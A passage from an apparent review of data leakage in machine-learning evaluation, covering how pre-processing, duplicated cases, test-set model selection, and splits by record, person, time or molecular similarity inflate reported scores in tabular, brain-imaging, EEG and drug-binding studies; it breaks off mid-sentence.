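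One pre-processing step made models look worse when it was fitted to all the data. Researchers often subtract from each brain feature the part that a regression on age, sex and head motion explains. When Rosenblatt and colleagues fitted this regression to all participants in their main dataset, r fell by 0.09 for reasoning, 0.06 for attention problems and 0.02 for age.

The algebra of regression suggests why. Let C be the table of covariates (age, sex and head motion) and X the adjusted brain features. A regression on everyone leaves no association between the two in the data as a whole, so

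C_trainᵀ X_train = −C_testᵀ X_test.

If the adjusted features still rise with age among the training participants, they must fall with age among the test participants. A model that uses the link in the training data to predict reasoning, which also depends on age, will be wrong in the test set. Fitting the regression to the training participants alone does not create this reversal.

### Steps that use the labels

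Target encoding replaces a category with the average label of its cases. Across the 1,208 of Roth's datasets that had categorical features, it raised the AUC by 0.021 on average, and the AUC rose in 80% of them. Sharma added a useless categorical feature with about five cases per value to each of the eight datasets, and the error raised the AUC by 0.024 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.049).

The average for target encoding depends heavily on one dataset, a survey about extramarital affairs, where the AUC rose by 0.098. In a dataset of wines, it rose by 0.0001. Without the survey, the average would fall from 0.024 to 0.014, below the average for feature selection.

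The survey is also the largest of Sharma's datasets, with 6,366 respondents, so a large sample does not protect against this error. The number of cases per category matters instead, and it stayed at about five however many respondents there were. The clean AUC was only 0.70 for the survey, compared with 0.997 for the wines, which left the encoded feature much more room to improve the survey predictions.

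To test feature selection, Sharma added between 150 and 300 noise features to each dataset and kept the 25 features most strongly related to the labels. Selecting them using all the data raised the AUC by 0.019 on average (95% interval 0.006 to 0.034). The increase was 0.051 in a synthetic dataset of 250 cases but only 0.0035 in the survey. It was about 0.025 for logistic regression and for nearest-neighbour models, which classify a case by the most similar training cases. For random forests it was only 0.007, perhaps because a forest can ignore many of the useless features.

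Roth added no noise features and found that the effect of selecting features before the split clearly depended on the ratio of features to cases. In 72 datasets with an ordinary ratio, selecting early raised the AUC by 0.001 on average. In 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten cases, it raised the AUC by 0.018 on average and by up to 0.10.

The brain-scan datasets have far higher ratios of features to participants, with dozens of features for every participant in all but the largest. Rosenblatt and colleagues kept the 5% of connections most closely correlated with the outcome. In their main dataset, selecting these connections using data from all participants raised r for attention problems from 0.01 to 0.48, so a model with no predictive value appeared moderately successful. r rose by 0.17 for reasoning, from 0.30, and by 0.03 for age, from 0.80. Across the four datasets,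 the increases ranged from 0.03 to 0.52, and the dataset with almost 8,000 participants was the least affected.

This error also changed the models' coefficients, which had a median correlation of only 0.39 to 0.72 with those of the clean models, depending on the dataset and the outcome. A neuroscientist who used a leaky model to identify the connections that matter for attention would have drawn different conclusions than from a clean model.

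### Copies of test cases in the training data

Sharma copied 20% of the test cases, with their labels, into the training set. The AUC rose by 0.015 on average (95% interval 0.004 to 0.028). It rose by 0.026 for random forests, 0.014 for nearest-neighbour models and 0.007 for logistic regression.

The effect depends on how well the model does without the copies. Suppose the clean AUC is A, and the model memorizes a share d of the test cases so well that it ranks the positive ones at the top and the negative ones at the bottom. Every pair with at least one memorized case is then in the right order. Errors remain only among the other pairs, a share (1 − d)² of the total, so the AUC rises by

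(1 − A)(1 − (1 − d)²).

With d = 0.2, this limit is 0.36(1 − A). That gives 0.095 for the synthetic dataset with a clean AUC of 0.735 and 0.005 for a breast cancer dataset with a clean AUC of 0.985. The measured increases, averaged over the three types of model, were 0.048 and 0.0025. In seven of Sharma's eight datasets, the increase was roughly a quarter to a half of the limit. The eighth, the iris flower dataset, showed no increase.

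Roth compared six types of model and reported a standardized effect for each: the average change in AUC divided by its standard deviation across datasets. With 10% of rows duplicated, the effect was 0.37 for naive Bayes, 0.44 for logistic regression, 0.78 for gradient-boosted trees, 0.90 for random forests, 1.01 for nearest neighbours and 1.11 for single decision trees. Roth attributes this order to how easily each model memorizes individual cases. An unrestricted decision tree can fit every training case exactly, while a forest averages over many trees and logistic regression has only one coefficient per feature.

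A small change can produce a large standardized effect if it is very consistent, so the raw changes are more useful for judging a reported score. Roth's online summary of the study, *Which leakage types actually matter?* (2026), reports that AUC rose by 0.024 for decision trees and 0.004 for naive Bayes at the same duplication rate.

Rosenblatt and colleagues duplicated the data of 20% of the participants and then split the dataset at random. In five-fold cross-validation, about 27% of the held-out scans would have an exact copy in the training data. In the main dataset, r rose by 0.28 for attention problems, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.04 for age. As with feature selection, the model that was weakest without leakage gained the most.

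Splitting families between the training and test data changed r by only 0.00 to 0.02, partly because relatives are much less alike than copies and partly because most participants had no relatives in the dataset. When Rosenblatt and colleagues kept only 563 pairs of twins, r still increased by just 0.02 to 0.04.

Oversampling before the split also puts copies of the same cases on both sides of it, and this mistake led to several near-perfect published predictions of preterm birth. Roth tested this mistake on 777 datasets with classes of unequal size. Simple copying had a standardized effect of 0.56, and SMOTE, which creates artificial cases by interpolating between real ones, had an effect of 0.55. In a subset of the data, the AUC rose by 0.247 with 50 cases and by 0.069 with 2,000.

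It is unclear how much of this is inflation. Roth describes the oversampling as "before splitting" and groups it with training on copies of test cases, which would make it a separation failure. But Roth also says the effect is smaller in large samples because the model depends less on the extra rows, and that would be equally true of oversampling only the training set, which is legitimate. An increase of 0.247 seems far too large to come from legitimate oversampling, so copies probably ended up in both the training and test data. In that case, the clean and leaky runs were not scored on the same cases. Either way, the experiment is weaker evidence than the ones with duplicated rows.

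### Choosing by the test score

Roth's best-known figure, an increase of 0.040 in AUC, comes from choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores. The ten came from a pool of nine random forests, five logistic regressions and five decision trees, and the score rose in 92% of datasets. The clean run picked one configuration at random, so the increase includes real differences between the models as well as luck and is not strictly inflation.

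Roth acknowledges this and estimates, at different sample sizes, how much of the gap between the best configuration and the random pick comes from real differences between the models and how much from chance. With 100,000 cases, chance differences between test scores are tiny, yet the gap was still 0.035, and Roth attributes 92% of it to real differences. At the median sample size of about 1,900, Roth attributes about 90% of the gap to chance.

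The 90% estimate relies on another experiment, in which Roth reported the best AUC from ten random seeds instead of the average, a gain of 0.045. Different seeds should give equally good models, so any such gain is luck. But in a second experiment, which used between 5 and 100 seeds, the gain was only 0.016 for random forests with ten seeds, and there was none for logistic regression. If luck adds 0.016, it can account for at most about 40% of the 0.040.

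The smaller figure is more credible. The gains for random forests in the second experiment were 0.012, 0.016, 0.021, 0.024 and 0.026 with 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 seeds. If the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.0104 across seeds, the expected maximum of k normal draws reproduces all five gains to within 0.001. A gain of 0.045 from ten seeds would require a standard deviation of 0.029, more than ten times the median in the placebo comparison. Roth does not explain the difference, but it may have arisen because the seeds in the experiment with the larger gain also changed the split. The online summary also differs from the paper. It gives a gain of 0.08 for 100 seeds and puts the effect of early stopping on test data at 0.013, whereas the paper has 0.008.

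The results for small numbers of candidates raise another doubt. With only one configuration available, each run gets a random one, so both should score the same on average, but the leaky run scored 0.021 lower. Roth blames noise in the test score, but noise that is equally likely to raise or lower a score does not change the average. Elsewhere Roth contrasts the leaky choice with a choice by "honest cross-validation". If the clean run chose that way, a single random configuration would be expected to do worse, and more of the 0.040 would be bias.

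A similar problem affects the experiment on choosing between algorithms, where the AUC rose by 0.013 whether the pool held one algorithm or eleven. A pool of one offers no choice, so that increase must come from some other difference between the two runs.

Roth divided the datasets into two halves and confirmed the main effects in the second half. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it cannot reveal a flaw in the design, because any such flaw would affect both halves. Roth had not released the raw results, so other researchers could not yet use them to resolve the discrepancies. The direction of the effect is clear from the theory and from Varma and Simon's simulations. Researchers could measure its size by scoring the chosen configuration on further untouched cases and subtracting that score from the winning test score.

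### The errors ranked by size

The table lists the average effects from the two studies of tabular data and the range of effects from the brain scans. Effects can be compared within a column, but not between AUC and r, because the units differ.

| Error | Roth, change in AUC | *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, change in AUC | Rosenblatt and colleagues, change in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressing out covariates on all data | – | – | −0.09 to 0.00 |
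| Site correction on all data | – | – | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Median-filling on all data | – | −0.001 | – |
| Rescaling on all data | 0.000 | 0.000 | – |
| Splitting families | – | – | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Early stopping on test data | 0.008 | – | – |
| Duplicated cases | 0.004 to 0.024 (10% duplicated) | 0.015 (20% of test cases) | 0.04 to 0.29 (20% of participants) |
| Feature selection on all data | 0.001, or 0.018 with many features | 0.019 | 0.03 to 0.52 |
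| Target encoding on all data | 0.021 | 0.024 | – |
| Best of ten configurations on test data | 0.040, partly real improvement | – | – |

All three studies found clear inflation from duplicated cases and from feature selection with many features, and none from the label-free steps they tested. The ranking of the larger errors is much less certain. Sharma's confidence intervals for target encoding, feature selection and duplicates overlap almost completely, and the ranking also depends on how much of each error the researcher introduced. When Roth duplicated 30% of rows, AUC rose by up to about 0.07, more than it did from picking the best of ten configurations.

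Most of these effects are larger in small samples. Roth drew subsamples of different sizes from 239 datasets. The gain from choosing configurations on the test data fell from 0.115 with 50 cases to 0.048 with 1,000, and the gain from choosing seeds fell from 0.137 to 0.056. The best-of-k formula predicts this decline. A single copied case also has more influence on the model in a small sample. Inflation from feature selection also grows with the number of candidate features, and studies in genetics and brain imaging often have both small samples and many features.

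Roth nevertheless concludes from a regression across seven of the experiments that a dataset's properties cannot predict how much an error matters. The regression estimates a single slope for sample size, averaged across all the errors, including those such as rescaling that have no effect at any size. The subsamples are better evidence because they vary the number of cases within the same datasets.

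These experiments are less informative about large samples. The gain from choosing seeds fell from 0.059 with 2,000 cases to 0.007 with 5,000, where the 1/√n rule predicts about 0.037. Roth switched to a different group of 152 larger datasets at 5,000 cases, so the change of datasets may explain part of the drop.

### Applying average effects to a published study

An error whose average effect is near zero can still distort the results of individual studies. Rosenblatt and colleagues repeatedly drew samples from their largest dataset and predicted reasoning scores with members of the same family in both the training and test data. In a single round of cross-validation, the error changed r by between −0.34 and +0.25 with 100 participants, and by between −0.12 and +0.13 with 400. If researchers are more likely to publish high scores, published studies will include more upward errors than downward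 ones, and their average inflation will exceed the average in the experiment.

The benchmark tables also differ from the data in many published studies. Roth and Sharma both split rows at random in these experiments. If several rows came from one patient, or from a period when conditions were changing, the clean score was already inflated, and subtracting it left that inflation out of the measured effect. Roth tested the effect of time order in a separate experiment, but tested grouped rows in only one dataset.

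Neither tabular study included neural networks, which Rosenblatt and colleagues expect to be more vulnerable because they can memorize data. Five of Sharma's eight datasets had an AUC above 0.95 before any error was introduced, so many errors could raise it only slightly. The AUC could rise much more in a difficult medical prediction where it is 0.65 without errors.

The inflation in a study with several errors is not the sum of the errors' average effects. Roth introduced four errors at once (rescaling, feature selection, duplicates and tuning on the test set) and found that in the median dataset their joint effect was 3% of the sum of their separate effects. Roth suggests that the strongest error limits the joint effect. This cannot fully explain the result, because the largest of four positive effects is at least 25% of their sum, well above 3%. Until someone explains the result, it is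 a poor guide to how errors combine.

The effect in a particular study can also be far larger than any of the averages for tabular data. When Korkmaz ran a leaky and a clean analysis on gene-expression data from several studies, with the same folds in each of 20 repeats, the leaky AUC was 0.791 and the clean one 0.611. Subtracting Roth's 0.040 from the leaky score would still have left it 0.14 too high.

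## Experiments that split repeated measurements by sample or by person

When a random split puts images or recordings of one person in both the training and test sets, a model can predict that person's label by recognising the person rather than detecting the disease. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) call this identity confounding in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*.

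Suppose each patient has five scans and a team randomly assigns 80% of all scans to the training set and the rest to the test set. For any test scan, the chance that the patient's other four scans are also in the test set is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. About 99.8% of test scans therefore have at least one scan from the same patient in the training set, and the average is 3.2. Even with only two scans per patient, the share is 80%.

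Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give an example with two healthy people, who walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease, who walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A model that predicts the disease from walking speed will misclassify the slow healthy person and the fast patient if it has not seen them before, so its accuracy is about 50%. If researchers have ten measurements of each person and split the measurements at random, the model learns that anyone who walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy, and its accuracy is 100%.

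### Brain scans cut into slices

An MRI scan is a three-dimensional image, but many researchers cut it into flat slices so that they can use neural networks designed for photographs. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) took eight slices from each person's scan and trained three networks to distinguish patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people. They ran every analysis twice with nested cross-validation, splitting the data into folds once by person and once by slice.

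On brain scans of 200 people from OASIS, a public collection, two versions of the VGG16 network each classified 66% of slices correctly when the data were split by person. When the data were split by slice, their accuracy was 94% and 97%. The table gives the average accuracy of all three networks on each dataset.

| Dataset | People | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS | 200 | 67% | 97% |
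| Alzheimer's, small samples from OASIS | 34 | 55% | 99% |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI | 200 | 68% | 96% |
| Parkinson's, PPMI | 200 | 48% | 95% |
| Parkinson's, Versilia | 34 | 49% | 95% |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 51% | 95% |

For the last row, the researchers gave each OASIS participant a random diagnosis, the same for all eight slices. A random diagnosis has no connection with the brain, so no model can be right about more than roughly half of new people. The split by person gave about that accuracy. The split by slice gave 95%, and the networks could have gained the extra 44 points only by recognising people. With real diagnoses, a gap between the two scores would not be enough to tell which was wrong, because the networks might have done badly on unseen people if they had too few people to learn from. If the researchers had drawn a separate random label for every slice, recognising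 the person would not have helped, and both splits should have given about 50%.

The score from the slice split was almost the same whether or not the networks had a real disease to detect, so it is very weak evidence that they could detect disease. The slice split therefore inflated accuracy most where the networks were worst at the real task. Cutting the OASIS sample from 200 people to 34 lowered the accuracy on new people by 12 points but slightly raised the accuracy with the slice split. A team relying on the slice split could wrongly conclude that it didn't need more patients.

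Better networks would probably have shown a smaller gap between splitting by slice and splitting by person. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks overfitted badly, with accuracies of up to 100% on the training data. They cite a study of 666 people in which accuracy was 79% when the data were split by person and 100% when they were split by slice.

Rahman (2026), in *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity*, found a similar gap with functional MRI, which records brain activity over time. The data came from 20 healthy people and 20 with early signs of Parkinson's disease. Four networks and a combination of two of them scored about 99% or more when Rahman split the data by image, but between 58% and 67% when the split was by person. The lower scores are very uncertain because the test set had only four people. Rahman also tried several splits by person and kept the one with the highest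 test accuracy, 81%. Rahman calls this a best case, but the abstract gives it as the top of a "more realistic" range of 60–81%, even though it was selected using the test data.

### EEG recordings cut into segments

Researchers often cut an EEG recording into segments of a few seconds, which gives a neural network thousands of training examples from a few dozen people. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues tested the effects of this practice in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (2024), using recordings from 98 patients at a memory clinic. Half had dementia due to Alzheimer's disease, and the others had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. Five minutes of recording from each patient were cut into about 150 two-second segments.

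Brookshire and colleagues used a network from an earlier Parkinson's study without changing or tuning it. Its accuracy was 99.8% (95% confidence interval 99.1% to 100.0%) when they split the data by segment and 53.0% (43.1% to 64.8%) when they split it by patient. The network had learned nothing detectable about the disease, even though the Alzheimer's patients were ten years older on average, which could have helped it. Other EEG models do predict diagnoses in new people, so an inflation of 47 points is not typical of every EEG study. But the researchers found that only 17 of 63 published studies had clearly avoided putting the same person's data in both the training and test sets.

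Some of the authors work for SPARK Neuro, a New York company that may have a commercial interest in how well rival EEG methods appear to work. However, the code for the networks is public, and academic groups have found the same pattern. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding*, a 2026 survey, calls splitting by segment "fundamentally flawed" for clinical EEG and mentions results that fell from above 95% to about 60% on new people.

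Splitting by person also shows how much a model's accuracy varies from person to person. In a teaching example by Baygin and colleagues with 30 people, accuracy was 97.0% when the data were split by segment and 71.0% when they were split by person. Accuracy for individual people ranged from 50% to 95%. A clinic would need to know that range, which the 97.0% figure doesn't show.

### Measuring how much a model recognises people

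Chaibub Neto and colleagues turn the random-label control into a general test. They shuffle the diagnoses among the participants, keeping all of each person's recordings under one label. They then split the data by recording, retrain the model and compute its AUC, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the model could not identify people from their recordings, the AUCs would centre on 0.5.

For smartphone voice recordings from 22 people, half of them with Parkinson's disease, the AUCs with shuffled diagnoses centred on 0.95. The AUC with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of these, so the model had learned little or nothing about the disease. In a task where people tapped on their phones, the real diagnoses gave a higher AUC than nearly all the shuffled ones, so that model had learned something about the disease as well as about the people.

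The shuffled AUCs were lower in larger groups, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of telling more people apart. This may be only part of the reason. Everyone in the smallest group had made at least 100 recordings, but the largest voice group, of 240 people, included anyone with at least ten, so the model had less material for learning each person's voice.

Two other studies tested directly whether classifiers can recognize individuals. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, classifiers trained on data split by record identified individual participants from their movements with 100% accuracy. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) trained a classifier to identify the person each EEG segment came from, without using diagnoses in training. They then looked up the diagnosis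 of the person identified. This procedure separated 33 people with depression from 30 healthy people perfectly (AUC 1.0).

Ugail and colleagues also examined why people are so easy to recognize from their EEG signals. They measured the strength of the signal in different frequency bands in 15 people over 199 days. Differences between people accounted for 70% of the variance in these measurements, and changes between sessions for only 2%.

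The inflation in the depression data was nevertheless modest. An ordinary classifier trained on the diagnoses had an AUC of 0.9996 when the researchers split the data by segment and 0.939 when they split it by person. The classifier did well on new people, so recognising people could raise its score only a little. A model's ability to recognise people shows that its score could be inflated, but the size of the inflation also depends on how well the model does without recognising them. Splitting by segment also made the results look far more precise than they were. Across ten repeats, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.0004 by segment and 0.045 by person.

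### Tasks in which each person has every label

Recognising a person reveals the label only if all of that person's data have the same label. In their second experiment, Brookshire and colleagues trained a network to detect epileptic seizures in recordings from 14 patients. They used equal amounts of seizure and non-seizure data from each patient, about 47 minutes of each in total, cut into 1.5-second segments. Accuracy was 79.1% (78.8% to 79.4%) when the data were split by segment and 65.1% (61.3% to 69.1%) when they were split by patient.

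The 14-point inflation is much smaller than the 47 points for Alzheimer's disease, but recognizing the patient can't explain it in the same way. The network may have learned what a seizure looks like in each patient, or it may have seen other segments of the same seizure during training. The non-seizure data also came from the start of each patient's recordings, so the network could have learned how that patient's signal changed later.

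Saeb and colleagues measured the effect in a task unrelated to disease. Thirty people carried a smartphone while they sat, stood, lay down, walked and went up and down stairs, and a random forest identified the activity from the phone's motion sensors. With a random split of the records, the error was about 2% however many people the researchers included. With a split by person, the error was 27% when they used two people and fell to about 7% when they used all 30 and held out one at a time. Adding people made the model better at recognising the activities of people it had not been trained on, but this improvement was not visible with the random split.

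This result is relevant to a gesture-recognition system for rescue drones, whose developers reported an accuracy above 99%. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, points out that they filmed only six people and put a random 10% of the data in the test set. Each person accounted for a sixth of the data on average, so the test set must have included people who were also in the training set. The reported accuracy therefore doesn't show how well the system recognizes gestures from new people, as a rescue drone would have to do.

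Varga attributes the high score to the network learning the habits of individual performers. If all six people made all the gestures, near-identical frames from the same video are at least as likely a cause. His other evidence, the unusually smooth learning curves and three language models' opinions about them, adds little to the evidence from the split itself. Because of the split, the study did not measure performance on new people. Varga gives no corrected accuracy, so the size of the inflation is unknown.

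### Stopping training on the test people

A study can split its data by person and still use the people in the test set to decide when to stop training. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, compared five ways of splitting EEG data by training more than 100,000 models with four networks. The networks had to identify which of 81 people had Parkinson's disease, classify 88 people as healthy or as having Alzheimer's disease or another dementia, and tell which of four hand movements 106 people were making or imagining. The last task is typical of brain-computer interfaces, which let people control devices with their brain signals.

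Three of the networks reached almost 100% accuracy in the two disease tasks with a split by segment. With a ten-part split by person, the best median accuracy was 85% for Parkinson's disease, where guessing would give 50%, and 58% for the dementias, where guessing would give 33%.

The researchers then held out one person at a time and compared two rules for when to stop training. Under the first, they stopped when the network did best on the test person. Under the second, they used a different person to decide when to stop, then scored the network on the test person. Median accuracy in the disease tasks was between 11% and 42% lower, in relative terms, under the second rule. For one network in the dementia task, median accuracy fell from 91% to about 52%. In the movement task, it was only 3% to 11% lower.

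These effects are much larger than the 0.008 increase in AUC that Roth found for early stopping on tabular data, probably because a single test person in a disease task has only one label. The network's predictions for that person's segments can switch together from one diagnosis to the other during training, so choosing the best moment to stop is close to choosing the right diagnosis. In the movement task, each person had all four labels, so a switch like this could not make every prediction correct.

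Some of the difference may be a real loss of accuracy, because data from one other person are an unreliable basis for deciding when to stop training. Del Pup and colleagues recommend using a group instead. They also concede that the comparison alone cannot show whether one score is too high or the other too low. In a preliminary check with another level of nesting, they found that the scores without a separate validation set were too high.

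The first stopping rule also made the weaker network look better. In the Parkinson's task, a larger network called DeepConvNet had a median accuracy of 100%, just ahead of the smaller ShallowConvNet at 99%. When a separate person's data determined when to stop training, the medians were about 82% for DeepConvNet and 88% for ShallowConvNet. But a separate validation set gives no protection if researchers choose it by its effect on the test score. Picking the most favourable validation person for each test person would have brought DeepConvNet's medians back up to 100% for Parkinson's disease and 99% for the dementias.

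### Is splitting by person always right?

Saeb and colleagues argued that researchers must split data by person when they want to diagnose new patients. In their supporting simulation, each feature was the sum of a disease effect, an offset specific to the person, and variation between that person's recordings. Larger personal offsets make new people harder to diagnose but people in the training data easier to recognise. The researchers trained random forests on between 4 and 32 simulated people and tested them on ten new ones. The error from the split by person was close to the error on the new people, while the error from the split by recording was far too low, especially in the smallest groups.

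In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), the journal published objections by one reviewer, the mathematician Max Little, comments by a second, Gaël Varoquaux, and a reply by Saeb's team. Little accepted that models can identify the person instead of detecting the disease, but denied that splitting by person is a general remedy.

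Little's main argument is that cross-validation requires the training and test data to be independent and to follow the same distribution. Suppose each person's recordings cluster around that person's typical values and vary independently within the cluster. A random split by recording then meets both requirements, but a split by person breaks the second because the test person's cluster is missing from the training data. Little showed that such clustering can occur in practice, using voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. Every person's values on one feature differed significantly from everyone else's, although successive recordings of the same person were almost uncorrelated. A model trained without some of the clusters may miss part of the real pattern, so the lower score from a split by person might come from underfitting.

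The argument about the distributions is sound, but it supports splitting by recording only for predictions about people already in the study. A new patient's cluster is also missing from the training data, so the mismatch that Little describes will also occur in a clinic. Independence within each cluster does not prevent identity confounding either. In *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) produced this confounding in simulated data where each person's measurements were independent and differed from other people's only in their average or spread.

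Underfitting can lower a score, but it cannot explain a high score on random labels, which have no pattern for a model to miss. In their Parkinson's data, Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of underfitting with splits by person and strong identity confounding with splits by recording. They concluded that underfitting alone could not explain the gap in scores between the two kinds of split, and that including more people would reduce it.

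Saeb's team replied that if a study has few participants and splits its data by recording, a model could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They also argued that if a study recruits at random from the target population, testing on participants left out of training is as good as testing on future patients.

Little was right that splitting by person leaves other faults in place. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model can detect age instead of disease, even in new people from the same study. Little also warned against holding out one person at a time, because people differ so much that the estimates vary widely. Varoquaux gave the same warning and recommended test sets of 10% to 20% of the data.

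Some researchers have since treated the results of the two splits as upper and lower limits on performance. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs with three blood samples each, calls it best practice to use both, because splitting by record overestimates performance and splitting by subject underestimates it. In the brain-scan experiments, those limits would have been 27 to 47 points apart. For predictions about new subjects, the evidence from random labels and simulations indicates that true performance is close to the lower limit, so the upper limit adds little.

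### New measurements of known people

Varoquaux argued that a model's intended use should determine how the data are split. Saeb and colleagues agree, and would split by time if the model will monitor patients whose earlier records it was trained on. A random split of the records is wrong for this purpose too, because the model would be trained on records made after the ones it is tested on for the same patient.

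Brain-computer interfaces are another case, since users can calibrate the device first. For these devices, Del Pup and colleagues accept tests on people already in the training data, as long as researchers do not present the results as evidence about new users. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends holding out whole sessions or blocks of recording, because segments recorded close together share slow drifts in the signal.

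The effect of ignoring that advice varies greatly. *CoupleFlow* (2026) examines models that use EEG to identify which of two speakers a person is listening to. Testing on parts of listening trials that had also supplied training data raised accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 points. Holding out whole trials but letting the same stories occur in both sets raised it by at most 2.0 points. Listeners in such experiments usually attend to one speaker throughout a trial, so a model can get the answer from signal features specific to that trial, just as a diagnostic model can use features specific to a patient.

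A model cannot use this shortcut to decode imagined speech if each session includes all the words. In *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026), splitting data from the same session, run or block between the training and test sets raised accuracy for people already in the training data by an average of only 1.6 points, compared with holding out a whole session, run or block. The six differences ranged from −1.9 to +4.0 points.

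## Experiments that split by date, place and similarity

Even when a dataset has no duplicate rows and every row comes from a different person, a random split tends to put test cases close to training cases. The neighbour may be a payment from the same week, a patch of forest a kilometre away or a protein with almost the same sequence. A model can then score well by repeating the neighbour's outcome, which won't work for cases that have no near neighbour in the training data. The score is more misleading when fewer of the model's future cases will have such neighbours.

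### Training on the past and testing on the future

A random split of dated records lets the model learn from later events, which can inflate its score if patterns in the data change over time, as when fraudsters change their methods. To measure the effect, Roth searched 1,853 datasets for columns with time-related names and found them in 129. Of these, 92 recorded currency prices and 14 others had genuine timestamps. In the remaining 23, the column (hours worked per week, for example) had nothing to do with the order of events.

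Testing in time order also changes the amount of training data. In walk-forward testing, a team trains on the earliest block of records, tests on the next block, adds that block to the training data and repeats. The first models have few cases to learn from, so they would score lower even if the data did not change over time. Roth therefore ran the procedure twice with the same block sizes, once in the true order and once after shuffling the rows. The difference in AUC between the two runs is the effect of time order alone.

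In the 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, shuffling raised the AUC by 0.023 on average. It changed the AUC by +0.002 in the datasets with irrelevant time columns and by −0.006 in the currency datasets. Roth included the currencies as a control, on the grounds that prices in an efficient market have no exploitable pattern over time. The currency results suggest that the procedure does not create a difference by itself. But they are poor evidence that random splits are safe for other dated records, because the performance of a model that has found no pattern does not drop when patterns change.

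The average of 0.023 combines very different results. The AUC rose in only eight of the 14 datasets, which could easily happen by chance. It rose by about 0.03 for an electricity market and a drug directory, and by 0.02 for road safety. For credit card fraud, it rose by 0.12 in a subsample of 20,000 transactions but by only 0.013 in the full set of 284,000. If the average includes the larger fraud figure, replacing it with the smaller one would lower the average to about 0.015. A team therefore cannot correct a random-split score by subtracting a standard amount for drift, and has to test its own data in time order.

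### Related molecules

Molecular datasets contain families of related proteins and families of slight variants that chemists have made of a useful molecule. Hospitals record which patient each scan came from, but nobody has recorded which family each molecule belongs to, so researchers have to infer the families from a measure of similarity.

In *Refnd*, Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) did this for 11,059 peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, with known potency against the bacterium *E. coli*. Their program links peptides whose sequences are more than about 50% identical, divides the network into densely linked groups, and assigns each whole group to one set. It then deletes any training peptide that is still linked to a test peptide. They compared this split with a random one and with one based on MMseqs2, a widely used clustering program. They cut the training sets of the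 other two splits to match the size of their own, about 5,200 peptides on average, so that a lower score could not be due to having less training data. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured potency, averaged over ten repeats.

| Split | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| By MMseqs2 cluster | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| By linked group (Refnd) | 0.516 | 0.505 |

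The neural network was clearly better than the linear model under the random split and slightly worse under the strictest one. Its apparent advantage probably came from training peptides that were related to the test peptides. The middle row shows that clustering only partly solves the problem. MMseqs2 takes shortcuts to save computing time, and many test peptides were still more than 50% identical to a training peptide.

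Lavertu and colleagues also grouped the test peptides from one random split by how similar each was to its closest match in the training data. The neural network's correlation was 0.729 for the 1,494 peptides whose closest match was at least 80% identical, and 0.498 for the 231 whose closest match was at most 50% identical. The second figure is close to the score under the strictest split. The comparison is rough, because a correlation also depends on how much potency varies within each group.

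Similar overlap affected CASF, a standard drug-design benchmark for predicting how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. Researchers usually train models on a collection called PDBbind and test them on CASF. Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, compared all the complexes (proteins with a molecule bound to them) in the two collections. They found that 49% of the CASF complexes had a counterpart in the training data with a similar protein, a similar molecule in a similar position, and nearly the same binding strength.

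To test how well copying alone could predict binding strength, they gave each test complex the average value of the five most similar training complexes. These predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the measured values, and their error was comparable to that of some published deep-learning models. The researchers then removed about 12% of the training complexes, including those that overlapped with the test data and many that nearly duplicated other training complexes. When they retrained Pafnucy, a published model, on the remaining data, its typical error on the benchmark rose from 1.05 to 1.48, on a scale where one unit is a tenfold difference in binding strength. A second published model, GenScore, lost much less accuracy.

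Deleting training data can also make a model worse, so a higher error does not by itself prove that the earlier score was inflated. Graber and colleagues could check this with their own model, GEMS, because 144 of the 285 complexes in the 2016 version of the benchmark had no close counterpart even in the full training data. On those 144, the error was 1.483 after training on the full data and 1.367 after training on the reduced data, so at least for GEMS, the smaller training set improved predictions for unfamiliar complexes.

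When trained on the full data, GEMS had an error of 1.223 on the whole benchmark, 0.26 lower than on the 144 unfamiliar complexes. Overlap probably accounts for most of this gap. The 144 complexes also seem to be slightly harder, since the version trained on the reduced data had an error of 1.308 on the whole benchmark, about 0.06 lower than on the 144. GEMS reached 1.308 only after the researchers had substantially changed its architecture. If they used benchmark scores to guide those changes, the benchmark served as a validation set, and the true error is somewhat higher.

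Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Leak Proof PDBBind*, had already reorganised the same collection to keep similar proteins and molecules apart, and *HonestAffinity* (2026) reports that correlation fell by 0.10 to 0.20 for several published models as a result. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) found 2,491 inactive molecules in both the training and validation sets of another drug-discovery benchmark. These were duplicates that a team could have found without measuring similarity.

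### Several kinds of new case in one dataset

A dataset of pairs, such as proteins and the molecules that bind to them, has at least two kinds of similarity. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, present a program that can reduce either kind or both. It looks for the split with the smallest total

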